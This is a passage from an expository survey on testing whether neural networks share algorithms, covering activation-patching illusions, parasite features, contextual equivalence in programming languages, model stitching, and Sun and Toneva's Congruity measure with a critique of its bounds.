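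A larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s had too many circuits to list, so the search covered only its last few layers, which had three neurons each. These layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. Using a larger network and natural images therefore does not remove the problem, though this result doesn't establish that language models have it too.

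The totals overstate the number of rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network may compute a gate twice. A neuron can also separate inputs by both OR and AND, as in the example above. But the XOR network matched two different algorithms perfectly, however one counts copies.

Simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account. Geiger, Harding and Icard think a simpler explanation can be better even if it fits the network less closely. If a network compares pairs correctly except on one input, an algorithm with that exception built in fits it perfectly, while the ordinary algorithm fits slightly worse. But the ordinary algorithm lets us describe the wrong answer as a mistake,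 and may be more useful for prediction.

Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several valid explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different quantities but give the same predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets us do so may be good enough. This reply works for D, where both groupings predict correctly, but it supports only the claim that a network implements an algorithm, not the claim that this is the algorithm the network uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria from causal abstraction, which would require a justification for every part left out, might reduce the number of explanations. D shows that even full constructive abstraction can leave more than one.

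### Patches through a normally silent pathway

Linear maps raise a difficulty of their own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that patching a direction in activation space can create an "interpretability illusion". Their toy network takes a number x and returns it, using three hidden units:

| Unit | Value | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | x | 0 |
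| H2 | 0 | 2 |
| H3 | x | 1 |

On an ordinary run, only H3 contributes to the output. H1 holds x but has no effect on the output, and H2 could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we patch the direction that points equally along H1 and H2, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. The patch adds 2 to both units, so H1 becomes 3, H2 becomes 2 and H3 stays at 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output. The patched direction appears to carry x through the network, but the patch changes the output only through H2, which is 0 on every ordinary input.

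To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into two parts, one of which lies in the null space of the outgoing weights, so moving along it cannot change the next layer's input. If patching only the other part has a much smaller effect than patching the whole direction, they call the result an illusion.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to H3, the unit everyone agrees is the right one. In the example above, patching H3 gives 5, but patching only the part outside the null space gives 1.8. The test would therefore reject the correct explanation too.

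This calculation depends on whether the patching vector is rescaled. The part outside the null space is a vector shorter than 1, and Wu and colleagues patch along it without rescaling it. They say that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make the apparent illusion larger. In this network, however, rescaling makes the output 5, and H3 passes. The suspicious direction also passes after rescaling, because its output rises from 2.6 to 5. Neither version of the test separates the two directions here.

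Wu and colleagues also make a broader reply that does not depend on that calculation. They argue that activations vary in whatever directions the inputs push them, and that there's no reason for these directions to avoid the null space of the next layer. In their view, a successful patch is a fact about the network's geometry, and the toy network has two valid descriptions. The toy network resembles the sum x − x + x, in which either positive x could count as the copy that reaches the output.

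Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real language models. In one experiment on GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues' patch to an MLP layer closed 46.7% of the gap between the scores of two names but produced the predicted name only 4.2% of the time. In another, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only match an algorithm that returns the source's answer, and that researchers should train on many examples and test on different ones. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search on GPT-2, a direction in the residual stream produced the predicted name about 70% of the time.

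### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder case, in which the patch links two unrelated properties. The example starts with a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" to agree with the subject. The model is then given an extra neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. The model is compared with an absurd algorithm that uses "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. A linear map can combine the new neuron with the direction that controls the verb, so that patching from a sentence about a woman makes the verb plural, as it would be under the absurd algorithm.

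Patching one coordinate of an invertible linear map changes the base activations h to

h + (r · (h_source − h)) w

The patch reads the difference between source and base along the direction r and writes it along w. r and w are the same for a rotation, but for other linear maps they can differ in direction and w can be long, provided that r · w = 1.

Suppose the first coordinate is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and the verb is plural when the second coordinate is above 0. All subjects are singular, so the second coordinate starts at −1. If a patch reads along r = (1, 0) and writes along w = (1, 1), patching a feminine source into a masculine base moves the state from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the verb becomes plural. A rotation that reads and writes along the diagonal moves the state only to (0, 0), which is on the boundary, so the verb stays singular. If the gender coordinate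 were −3 or 3 instead, the rotation would also make the verb plural. Rotations can therefore produce the same effect, but they need a stronger gender signal.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the direction that separates the inputs discriminating and the one that controls the output steering. They speak of a parasite feature when an alignment map links two such directions that operate independently in the model. For two directions that are not parallel, they prove that a suitable linear map exists if

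gap / spread > (max + s) / 2d

Here d and s are the distances from zero beyond which the discriminating and steering directions give clear results. The gap is the smallest distance between any state and the steering threshold, max is the largest value along the steering direction, and the spread is the largest difference between inputs of the same class along the discriminating direction. The right-hand side is the amplification that guarantees that patches between classes change the output. The left-hand side is the amplification at which patches within a class might start to change it too. The condition ensures that some amplification lies between these two values. The proof also requires that the model give the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, because it shows only that patches within a class leave the output unchanged.

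Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates, and patched one of the two. They trained this combined map to make gender control the verb in three language models. In Qwen2-1.5B, patches at the best layer multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT2-medium, the plain rotation did slightly better, with a factor of about 13 compared with about 12 for the combined map. For comparison, a map trained on genuine subject-verb agreement reached a factor of about 74 in Pythia-1B.

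Their other main task tests a plausible hypothesis, unlike the one that gender controls number. Adding 27 and 64 involves adding the ones digits, carrying a 1 and adding it to the tens. If a model represents the carry, patching in the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right. Rotations had failed to find the carry, but the slightly more flexible map found a coordinate that seemed to control it.

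Three further tests suggest that the coordinate was a parasite:

- The researchers trained the map to make the carry change the answer by some other number from 1 to 9, which no addition algorithm would do. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number.
- They removed the map's two coordinates from the activations. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that ordinary addition does not rely on these coordinates.
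- They moved states across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the outputs. The carry separated the inputs along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For genuine verb agreement, the two directions lined up, and each input already lay in the region that produced its own verb form.

The model may still represent the carry in some non-linear way that the search missed.

Testing on new inputs does not reliably expose such features. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and trained the map to make the topic, food or entertainment, control whether the model called the sentiment positive or negative. When they tested the map with nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, the patches still multiplied the odds of the predicted label by about 37. The map had learned something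 general about the activations, since the model does distinguish food from entertainment and has a direction that controls the sentiment label, but the link between the two came from the map.

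## Contextual equivalence: swapping a part inside every surrounding system

Contextual equivalence does not require choosing a map between internal states, because it depends only on whether a system's results change when one part replaces another.

### Programs with a hole

A context is a program with a hole, written C[−]. Filling the hole with a part M gives the program C[M]. For example, filling the hole in ([−] + 1) × 2 with 3 gives (3 + 1) × 2, which returns 8. Two parts M and N are contextually equivalent if C[M] and C[N] have the same observable result for every context C. In *Contextual Equivalence in Higher-Order Typed Languages*, Andrew Pitts traces the idea to James Morris's 1968 doctoral thesis, *Lambda Calculus Models of Programming Languages*.

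The definition leaves open what counts as a complete program and which results an observer can see. The choice of results often matters less than one might expect, because a larger context can turn a difference the observer can't see into one they can. Pitts shows in *Operationally-Based Theories of Program Equivalence* that, for a small functional language, an observer only needs to see whether a program returns 42. If C[M] returns 7 and C[N] returns 8, the larger context "if C[−] = 7 then 42 else 0" returns 42 for M but not for N. But some choices do change which programs count as equivalent. An observer who sees only numbers and truth values cannot distinguish a function that runs forever on every argument from an expression that runs forever without producing a function, but an observer who also sees whether a program has produced a function can.

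Equivalent parts can store different values. In an example from Pitts's *Operational Semantics and Program Equivalence*, two functions each keep a private running total that starts at 0. One adds each argument to its total and returns the total. The other subtracts each argument and returns the total with its sign reversed. After the arguments 3 and 4, one holds 7 and the other −7, but both have returned 3 and then 7. Programs in this language can access the totals only by calling the functions, so no context distinguishes the two functions.

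Another of his examples looks just as harmless. Two functions each take a storage location and return one of two private locations:

| Function | Returns |
|---|---|
| f | b if the argument is a, otherwise a |
| g | d if the argument is d, otherwise c |

When a context passes in a location from outside, f returns a and g returns c, neither of which the context has seen before. If the context then passes the result back in, f returns a different location, b, while g returns c again. A test that calls each function only once would not reveal this difference.

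### Equal parts build equal wholes

Contextual equivalence is a congruence, meaning that it is an equivalence relation and that if M and N are equivalent, so are C[M] and C[N] for every context C. If some context D separated C[M] from C[N], then the context D[C[−]] would separate M from N, which is impossible because M and N are equivalent. Agreement within a tolerance of 0.01 is not a congruence, because a context that multiplies by 1,000 turns a gap of 0.01 into a gap of 10.

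Contextual equivalence is also the coarsest relation that is both compatible and adequate, a theorem that Pitts credits to Andrew Gordon and Søren Lassen. A relation is compatible if applying the same construct of the language to related parts gives related wholes. It is adequate if related complete programs have the same observable result. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any compatible and adequate relation, and suppose that it relates M to N.
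2. A context consists of the language's constructs, applied one after another. By compatibility, the relation therefore holds between C[M] and C[N] for every context C.
3. By adequacy, C[M] and C[N] have the same observable result whenever they are complete programs.
4. Since this is true for every context, M and N are contextually equivalent.

Every pair related by a compatible and adequate relation is therefore contextually equivalent. Contextual equivalence is also compatible, by the argument about D and C, and adequate, because a hole with nothing around it is a context. Finer relations, such as having identical code, also make swaps safe, but they exclude many harmless ones. Any relation that includes a pair that isn't contextually equivalent will allow some swap that changes a result.

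### How to cover infinitely many contexts

One context is enough to prove that two parts differ, but a proof that they are equivalent has to cover every context, including those that copy the part or pass it to another function. Robin Milner found a shortcut in 1977 for PCF, a small functional language with numbers, truth values and recursion. By his context lemma, two self-contained parts of a PCF program are equivalent if they give the same results whenever we apply them to enough arguments to get a number or truth value, so we don't need to check any other contexts.

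Samson Abramsky's applicative bisimulation extends this approach to other languages. *A categorical framework for congruence of applicative bisimilarity in higher-order languages* (2021) defines it as a relation that pairs two programs only if, whenever one evaluates to a function, the other does too, and the two functions give paired programs for every argument. We can think of it as an ordinary bisimulation in which the observer chooses an argument at each step. The hard part is proving that bisimilarity is a congruence, which researchers usually do with a method that Douglas Howe introduced in 1989. Bisimilarity then implies contextual equivalence and, according to *Higher-Order Behavioural Conformances via Fibrations* (2025), is usually much easier to prove than contextual equivalence directly.

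Pitts proves that a similar bisimilarity coincides with contextual equivalence in his language, and uses it to compare two programs that produce infinite lists. The first makes the list x, F(x), F(F(x)) and so on, then applies F to every entry. The second makes the same kind of list but starts it at F(x). Both resulting lists begin with F(x), and the rest of each has the same form as the whole, with F(x) in place of x. Pairing the two lists for every choice of x therefore gives a bisimulation, so no context can distinguish the two programs.

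### Parallel-or

Whether two programs are contextually equivalent depends on which contexts the language can express. The standard example, from Plotkin (1977), uses parallel-or, a function that takes two truth values and returns true if either is true, even if computing the other never ends. A computer could do this by running both computations side by side. The language PCF runs one computation at a time, so a function that needs its arguments must compute one of them first, and if that computation never ends, the function never returns.

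The lecture *Full Abstraction*, from the University of Cambridge, gives a version with two test programs, T1 and T2. Each takes a function f of two truth values and makes three checks, where Ω is a computation that never ends:

- f(true, Ω) returns true.
- f(Ω, true) returns true.
- f(false, false) returns false.

If f passes, T1 returns true and T2 returns false. Otherwise, both run forever. No function in PCF can pass. A function that evaluates its first argument first gets stuck on the second check, and one that evaluates its second argument first gets stuck on the first check. A function that uses neither argument always gives the same answer, so it cannot return true on the first check and false on the third. T1 and T2 therefore run forever on every PCF function, which makes them contextually equivalent. If we add parallel-or to the language, the context that applies the test program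 to parallel-or returns true for T1 and false for T2.

A mathematical model of a language assigns a meaning to each program part, and the example also shows that a model can assign different meanings to contextually equivalent parts. A model is fully abstract if two parts have the same meaning exactly when they are contextually equivalent. The standard model of PCF includes parallel-or among its functions, so it gives T1 and T2 different meanings and is not fully abstract. Plotkin proved that the corresponding model is fully abstract for PCF with parallel-or added.

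### Parts of a network

To apply the definition to a network, let f be a part that takes a vector of d numbers and returns another, as an MLP layer does. Suppose that f has no memory and that the rest of the system can reach it only through its inputs and outputs. A context is then any system with a slot for the part, and the observer sees the system's final output. Two parts f and g are equivalent in all contexts exactly when f(v) = g(v) for every v in Rᵈ, the set of all such vectors:

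- Suppose f and g agree on every vector. Run any context once with each part. The two runs are identical until they first use the slot, so both parts receive the same vector and return the same vector. The runs then stay identical until the next use of the slot, and so on to the end.
- Suppose f and g differ on some vector v, for instance in the third coordinate. Take a context that always feeds v into the slot and outputs the third coordinate of the result. Its output depends on which part is in the slot.

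This works like a context lemma, since testing the part on each vector is enough. An attention layer also uses other tokens' vectors, so its input is the whole list of vectors.

A real network uses only a small part of Rᵈ. If we fix the earlier layers and the possible prompts, only certain vectors can reach the slot. If the later layers may still vary, f and g are equivalent exactly when they agree on these reachable vectors. If we fix the later layers too, f and g can be equivalent even when they differ on reachable vectors, as long as the later layers discard the difference.

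For example, suppose the slot takes a single number and the layer before it ends in a ReLU, so the number is never negative. Then f(v) = v and g(v) = ReLU(v) are interchangeable. But if someone subtracts 3 from the number before it reaches the slot, 1 becomes −2, and f returns −2 while g returns 0.

### Where to cut the parity programs

The test compares only the functions that two parts compute, not how they compute them. So, like input-output equivalence, it counts all four parity programs as the same if we treat each one as a whole part that receives only bits.

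Cutting the programs after their first step gives a different verdict. A's first step turns x1 and x2 into x1 XOR x2, and C's turns them into x1 + x2. On the input 1, 1, 0, they pass on 0 and 2, with these effects:

| What comes next | After A's first step | After C's first step |
|---|---|---|
| Add x3 and take the parity (C's second step) | 0 | 0 |
| XOR with x3 (A's second step) | 0 | 1 |
| Check whether the value is 2 | no | yes |

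The two first steps are interchangeable before C's second step on every input, but not before a reader that checks for a 2. C's first step also fails in A, because XOR returns 1 whenever its two inputs differ, as 2 and 0 do.

A claim that two systems share their intermediate steps therefore needs a test at each interface between those steps. Multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is equivalent to multiplying by 6 and then by 1 if each whole calculation is treated as one part, but swapping only the first step or only the second changes the result. Testing at more interfaces makes the comparison finer, and someone has to decide which interfaces the claim covers.

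### Contexts that occur in practice

Few people need a part to work in every conceivable context. But networks regularly meet contexts other than the one in which somebody tested them:

- Other prompts can send new vectors into the part.
- Steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour, can produce inputs that no prompt would.
- Fine-tuning can make later layers use a difference that they previously ignored.
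- A new downstream reader, such as a classifier that flags harmful requests from the activations, may also rely on such a difference.

Checking that a swap leaves a model's answers unchanged on a fixed set of prompts covers none of these cases. This matters for replacement models and in robotics. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) is about self-driving systems in which engineers update the perception module and want the driving policy that uses its output to keep working.

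### Model stitching

Researchers already swap parts between networks in experiments. In model stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015, researchers join the early layers of one network (the sender) to the later layers of another (the receiver). A direct swap would usually fail, because even two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons are incompatible. Researchers therefore insert a small stitching layer, usually an affine map (a linear map plus a shift), and train only that layer.

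Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measured the stitching penalty, which is the error of the combined network minus that of the intact receiver. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points for image classifiers trained from different random starting points, and at most about 5 when one network had learned from labelled images and the other without labels. A sender trained on more data could improve a weaker receiver. When they stitched in an untrained sender as a control, the penalty was high, especially at later layers. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) likewise found that a single affine layer could often join networks of the same architecture without much loss.

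Stitching is a much weaker test than contextual equivalence. It tries the sender in only one context, the receiver's later layers, on one set of test inputs, and usually measures only accuracy. It also allows an affine change of coordinates. One network's early layers may work in another network even when the reverse swap fails. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that stitching works best when the architectures are similar.

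### When the stitch creates the match

Training the stitching layer may create the match, which is the same problem that training an alignment map raises. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that they could stitch a late layer of one small image network to a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch was giving the receiver activations that differed from its usual ones but led to similar results.

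Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this by stitching networks to themselves. A sensible measure should rate each layer as most similar to itself. Between two networks that differ only in their random starting points, it should pick out the corresponding layer. They trained ten networks of each of two types, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, and compared two ways of fitting the stitch. Task training adjusts it until the combined network classifies images correctly. Direct matching makes its output as close as possible to the receiver's usual activations. In both cases they scored similarity by the combined network's accuracy, and they counted how often the right layer came out on top:

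| Comparison | Task training | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, ResNet-18 | 63.8% | 100% |
| Same network, vision transformer | 24.2% | 100% |
| Different networks, ResNet-18 | 35.3% | 66.4% |
| Different networks, vision transformer | 10.0% | 11.9% |

Task training started from the direct match, so the training itself caused the failures within a single network. Balogh and Jelasity attribute these failures mainly to activations outside the range that the receiver normally gets. The receiver's later layers can give the right answer on such activations even though the two representations differ. But direct matching did little better than task training at finding corresponding layers in different vision transformers.

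Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built cases where they knew two networks used different information. One network classified images of digits by shape, and the other by background colour. On test images where each digit always had its own colour, they could stitch the colour network into the shape network at every layer they tried, and the result was more accurate than the shape network alone. The test included no images in which colour and shape disagreed, although those are the inputs most likely to show a difference between the two networks.

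The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. Smith and colleagues therefore removed the digits altogether, and went on to stitch together networks with nothing obvious in common:

| Sender | Receiver trained on | Accuracy after stitching | Receiver's accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on plain patches of colour | Grey digits | 100% at every layer | 99.0% |
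| Clusters of random noise, one for each class | ImageNet photographs | 100% from the fourth block on | 76.1% |
| Network trained on photographs | Birdsong | 88.4% at the last layer | 78.0% |

In these experiments the stitch learned the sender's task, so the two accuracies in each row are for different tasks. Smith and colleagues departed from the usual procedure in this way to rule out leaked information. They also stitched a digit network to itself so that it labelled each digit as the next one up, for example a 7 as an 8. This worked especially well in the later layers.

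Their explanation is that the sender had already sorted its inputs into well-separated clusters, so an affine map could send each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired label. This also shows a limit of the control with an untrained sender, because an untrained network does not sort its inputs by class, whereas the noise clusters were sorted from the start. However, the noise failed at the first two blocks of the ImageNet network, with accuracy below 5%. As with alignment maps, a failure may only mean that training did not find a good map.

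*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that when researchers matched the activations of two large vision models at the stitch, a relatively large difference remained at the receiver's final layer. Later layers can magnify a small mismatch at the stitch, just as the context that multiplies by 1,000 magnifies a small difference.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, try to repair the method by also testing features the sender doesn't use. They start with random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations nearly match those for a real training image. If the sender uses only colour, the new image may have the right colour but no digit. They then train the stitch on these images, for instance to reproduce the intact receiver's responses to them, and test the combined network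 on ordinary images. A receiver that uses shape may respond very differently to an image without a digit than to the original. If so, the stitch learns the wrong map, and the combined network's outputs no longer match the receiver's.

With this change, networks that relied on different information no longer looked misleadingly similar. Athanasiadis and colleagues also found that ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs were less alike than earlier stitching studies had suggested. They tested only small image classifiers. Because no objective measure of similarity exists, they judged the method partly by whether its results fitted their expectations.

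## Comparing whole sets of implementations, and degrees of sameness

Stitching compares two particular networks, and the result can depend on quirks of either one. Sun and Toneva instead compare sets of networks. An interpretation is an algorithm proposed to explain a network, and its implementations are all the networks it correctly describes. Sun and Toneva call two interpretations equivalent if and only if they have the same implementations. They want to find out whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is. If a small language model and a large one use the same algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply the results to the large one.

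### Sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva build their definitions on causal abstraction. They define a circuit as a causal model that has real-valued variables and gives the same output as the network on every input in a task. An interpretation A is a simpler causal model that abstracts the circuit with an output error of at most η. They then keep the circuit's variables fixed and vary the rules that compute them, which is like fixing an architecture and varying the weights. A set of rules is an implementation of A if A is an interpretation of the resulting circuit under at least one alignment map from an allowed class Π.

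Let d measure how far apart two circuits' activations are over the task. It gives two further quantities:

- Interpretive equivalence, d_interp, is the Hausdorff distance between two sets of implementations. Measure how far each member of either set is from the nearest member of the other set, and keep the largest result. Despite the name, a smaller value means that the interpretations are closer to equivalent.
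- Interpretive compression, κ, is the diameter of one set, meaning the largest distance between any two implementations of the same interpretation.

For the parity programs, suppose A, B and C are the only possible circuits, and let d be the average difference between two circuits' middle values over the eight inputs. Algorithm A has two implementations, programs A and C, because C abstracts to A. Algorithms B and C are each implemented only by their own program. So κ is 0.5 for A and 0 for the other two.

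| Pair | d between the programs | d_interp between the algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first row has two different numbers because program C, which also implements A, is 0.75 away from B. The second row shows that C can implement A without being equivalent to it. Sun and Toneva prove that, under conditions on the sets and the allowed maps, exact equivalence holds if and only if each interpretation is an abstraction of the other. No two of the parity programs met this two-way requirement.

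### If the level of description is free

These definitions depend on a choice of variables and of allowed maps. One might prefer a definition without such choices, on which two networks share an algorithm if some description makes them match. Sun and Toneva show in their Theorem E.1 that this relation would be no finer than input-output equivalence. Take any two networks with the same outputs on a task, each with a circuit. The theorem makes three claims:

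1. The two circuits have abstractions that are the same up to relabelling. The proof uses the one-step algorithm that goes straight from input to output, which is the same for both networks because their outputs are equal.
2. There is another network with the same outputs whose circuit abstracts to both of the original circuits. It runs the two side by side and averages their outputs.
3. If each circuit has a variable that never affects the output, a reversible relabelling turns one circuit into the other. A single real number has room to encode a whole list of real numbers, so the unused variable can hold everything the relabelling needs to store.

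Program D, which implements both A and B, illustrated the second claim, and the spare copy of x2 that let A pass as B illustrated the third. The printed proof of the third claim pairs up possible values but does not check the values on actual runs. The relabelling can get those values right only if it can also read the input, because an unused variable that always holds 1 cannot supply them.

Sun and Toneva conclude that a useful comparison must fix a level of description and restrict the maps. If a circuit counts as its own interpretation and only one map is allowed, it has a single implementation, κ is 0, and equivalence requires identical weights. If the interpretation is the one-step algorithm and every map is allowed, every circuit with the right outputs is an implementation. Sutter and colleagues prove that unrestricted maps have much the same effect on more detailed algorithms.

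### The Congruity algorithm

Nobody can list every implementation of an unknown algorithm, so the method, called Congruity, uses samples. Sun and Toneva reason that if two networks share an interpretation, suitable changes to one should make it look like the other. Given networks h1 and h2 and a number of rounds n, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Set a counter s to 0.
2. Make two variants of h1 and two variants of h2 by changing parts that do not matter for the task.
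3. Record the variants' hidden activations on the task's inputs.
4. Take one variant of h1. If it is at least as close to the other variant of h1 as to a variant of h2, add 1 to s.
5. Do the same starting from a variant of h2.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been n rounds, then return 1 − |s/n − 1|.

The measure of closeness, d_repr, is the error that remains after fitting the best linear map from one network's activations to the other's, among maps that don't lengthen any vector. The algorithm fits a map in each direction and keeps the larger error.

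Let p1 and p2 be the proportions of rounds in which steps 4 and 5 add 1, so that s/n = p1 + p2. If both networks' variants come from the same set, the nearer one is equally likely to come from either network. Both proportions are then about 0.5, and the score is about 1. If the two sets are far apart, both proportions are 1 and the score is 0.

The score is also 1 when p1 = 1 and p2 = 0, which can happen when the two sets are separate. Suppose the variants of h2 lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle and those of h1 are bunched at its centre. Variants of h1 are then closer to each other than to variants of h2, but variants of h2 are further from each other than from variants of h1. Ties cause the opposite error. If the changes leave all activations as they were, all distances are 0 when a network is compared with itself, so every comparison adds 1 and the score is 0.

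### Three experiments

Sun and Toneva first used the six procedures from the opening section, which decide whether a list is a permutation of the numbers from 1 to 10. They wrote the procedures in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be compiled into transformers. One procedure sorts the list and checks that the differences between neighbours are all equal. A second sorts it and checks that odd and even numbers alternate. A third counts how many elements are smaller than each element and looks for repeated counts. Each procedure had 100 variants, with two to six layers, two to eight attention heads per layer and vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers.

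Congruity was high between variants of the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The 0.43 seems to include each sorting procedure's comparison with itself. If so, comparisons between different sorting procedures averaged less than 0.43. These results show that the method can recover known groups under favourable conditions. The conditions were favourable because Sun and Toneva had trained each variant to respond to interchange interventions in the same way as its hand-written original, so variants of one procedure were likely to be similar internally.

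The second experiment used indirect-object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names, as in the earlier example of Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found one circuit in two GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model. They replaced the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with those from a sentence in which the names were swapped, and compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. Two cross-family pairs scored higher than the others, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

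The models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the grouping. But the method may have grouped them by family rather than by circuit, since the two families also differ in training data and architecture. The experiment couldn't rule this out because it included no models from different families with the same circuit, or from the same family with different circuits.

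In the third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2: naming a word's part of speech after a few examples, such as "tree:noun", and ordinary next-token prediction on 100 sentences from the web. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens, and no different for articles and prepositions. It was clearly higher for sentence-ending punctuation and for closing brackets and quotation marks, which depend largely on grammar. It was only slightly higher for opening brackets and for punctuation in general. The pattern fits their prediction, but the theory behind the method assumes one shared task with similar outputs, and these two tasks have different inputs and answers.

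### What the bounds establish

Sun and Toneva also give an upper and a lower bound on d_interp. The bounds contain four kinds of error term:

- δ1 and δ2 say how accurately each layer of a network predicts its output through a linear map, and how accurately the output predicts each layer.
- Δ is the largest difference between the two networks' outputs.
- ω says how accurately the recorded activations capture what d measures in the circuit.
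- Lip(ρ1) says how much the step from circuit to recorded activations can magnify a difference.

The upper bound is

d_interp(A1, A2) ≤ κ(A1) + κ(A2) + 2ω + d_repr + δ1 + δ2 + Δ

The proof starts with one implementation chosen from each set. Every other member of a set lies within κ of the chosen one, so the distance between the sets is at most the two diameters plus the distance between the chosen pair. For parity algorithms A and B, this first step gives 0.75 ≤ 0.5 + 0 + 0.5. The bound is informative only when compression is low. If an interpretation has very different implementations, similar activations in two networks are weak evidence about the rest of the two sets.

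The lower bound is

d_interp(A1, A2) ≥ (d_repr − δ1 − δ2 − Δ) / (Lip(ρ1) + 1)

The bound is meant to show that networks with very different activations cannot have nearly equivalent interpretations, but it doesn't, because a lemma in the same paper proves that d_repr is never more than δ1 + δ2 + Δ. One can map the first network's activations to its output with error δ1, move to the second network's output with error Δ, and map that to the second network's activations with error δ2. The numerator is therefore never positive, and the bound only guarantees that a distance is at least some number that is zero or negative, which is true of any distance.

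The cause is the requirement that the output nearly determine every layer, which Program A cannot meet. When A's output is 0, m may be 0 or 1, so any prediction of m from the output is off by at least 0.5 on some input. Sun and Toneva describe similarity of representations as necessary and sufficient for interpretive equivalence. The lower bound does not support the claim that similarity is necessary, so the evidence for that claim comes from the experiments.

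Another result concerns Congruity itself. Let p be the probability that two variants of h1 are closer to each other than to a variant of h2. The paper states that for any ε > 0,

p ≥ 1 − P(d_repr between variants of h1 > κ(A1) + ε) − P(d_repr between h1 and h2 < d_interp(A1, A2) − ε)

This cannot hold for every ε. A very large ε makes both probabilities zero, so p would have to be 1 even for two identical interpretations, where it should be 0.5. The argument works if ε is less than half the difference between d_interp and κ. Congruity can then distinguish two interpretations if their sets are further from each other than the members of the first set are from one another, and if d_repr reflects those distances.

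### Linear maps and the choice of interventions

A linear comparison can miss a match. C's middle value n determines A's m, but m is 0 when n is 0 or 2, so the straight line that best predicts m from n over the eight inputs is flat. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024) likewise describes representations that are strongly similar in ways no linear transformation captures. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) cites recurrent networks that solved a task with similar dynamics even though their activations had different geometry.

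Conversely, linear networks can have similar representations while computing different functions, as *Not all solutions are created equal* shows. One reason is that a representation can hold information that later layers never use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats representational similarity as similarity on the task of reconstructing the input, and proves that this similarity extends to every task whose answer the input determines. By that standard, two layers that both keep a full copy of the input are alike, regardless of what later layers compute. Other measures might group networks differently, since *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that measures often give conflicting results about which systems are similar.

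The choice of changes in step 2 matters even more. Sun and Toneva say that it entirely determines the level at which Congruity compares interpretations. Suppose we make variants of program A. If we may change only unused parts, every variant still computes m, so C is not one of them. If we may also replace m with any number that is odd exactly when m is, C is a variant of A. If we may make any change that preserves the output, B and D are variants too. The permutation experiment used newly trained networks with different architectures, while the GPT-2 and Pythia experiment changed only heads outside the circuit. The 0.43 in one and the 0.13 in the other therefore don't measure sameness on a common scale.

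### Why "within 0.1" is not an equivalence relation

Congruity returns a number rather than a yes or no, and there is a good reason to want one. Exact bisimulation is brittle for systems with probabilities. As Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, note, an arbitrarily small change to one probability can make two bisimilar states non-bisimilar. One remedy is to allow a tolerance ε. Two states are ε-bisimilar if some reflexive and symmetric relation R pairs them and, for every pair s and t in R,

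- s and t have the same label, and
- for any set of states, the probability that s moves into it is at most ε more than the probability that t moves to a state that R pairs with one of its members.

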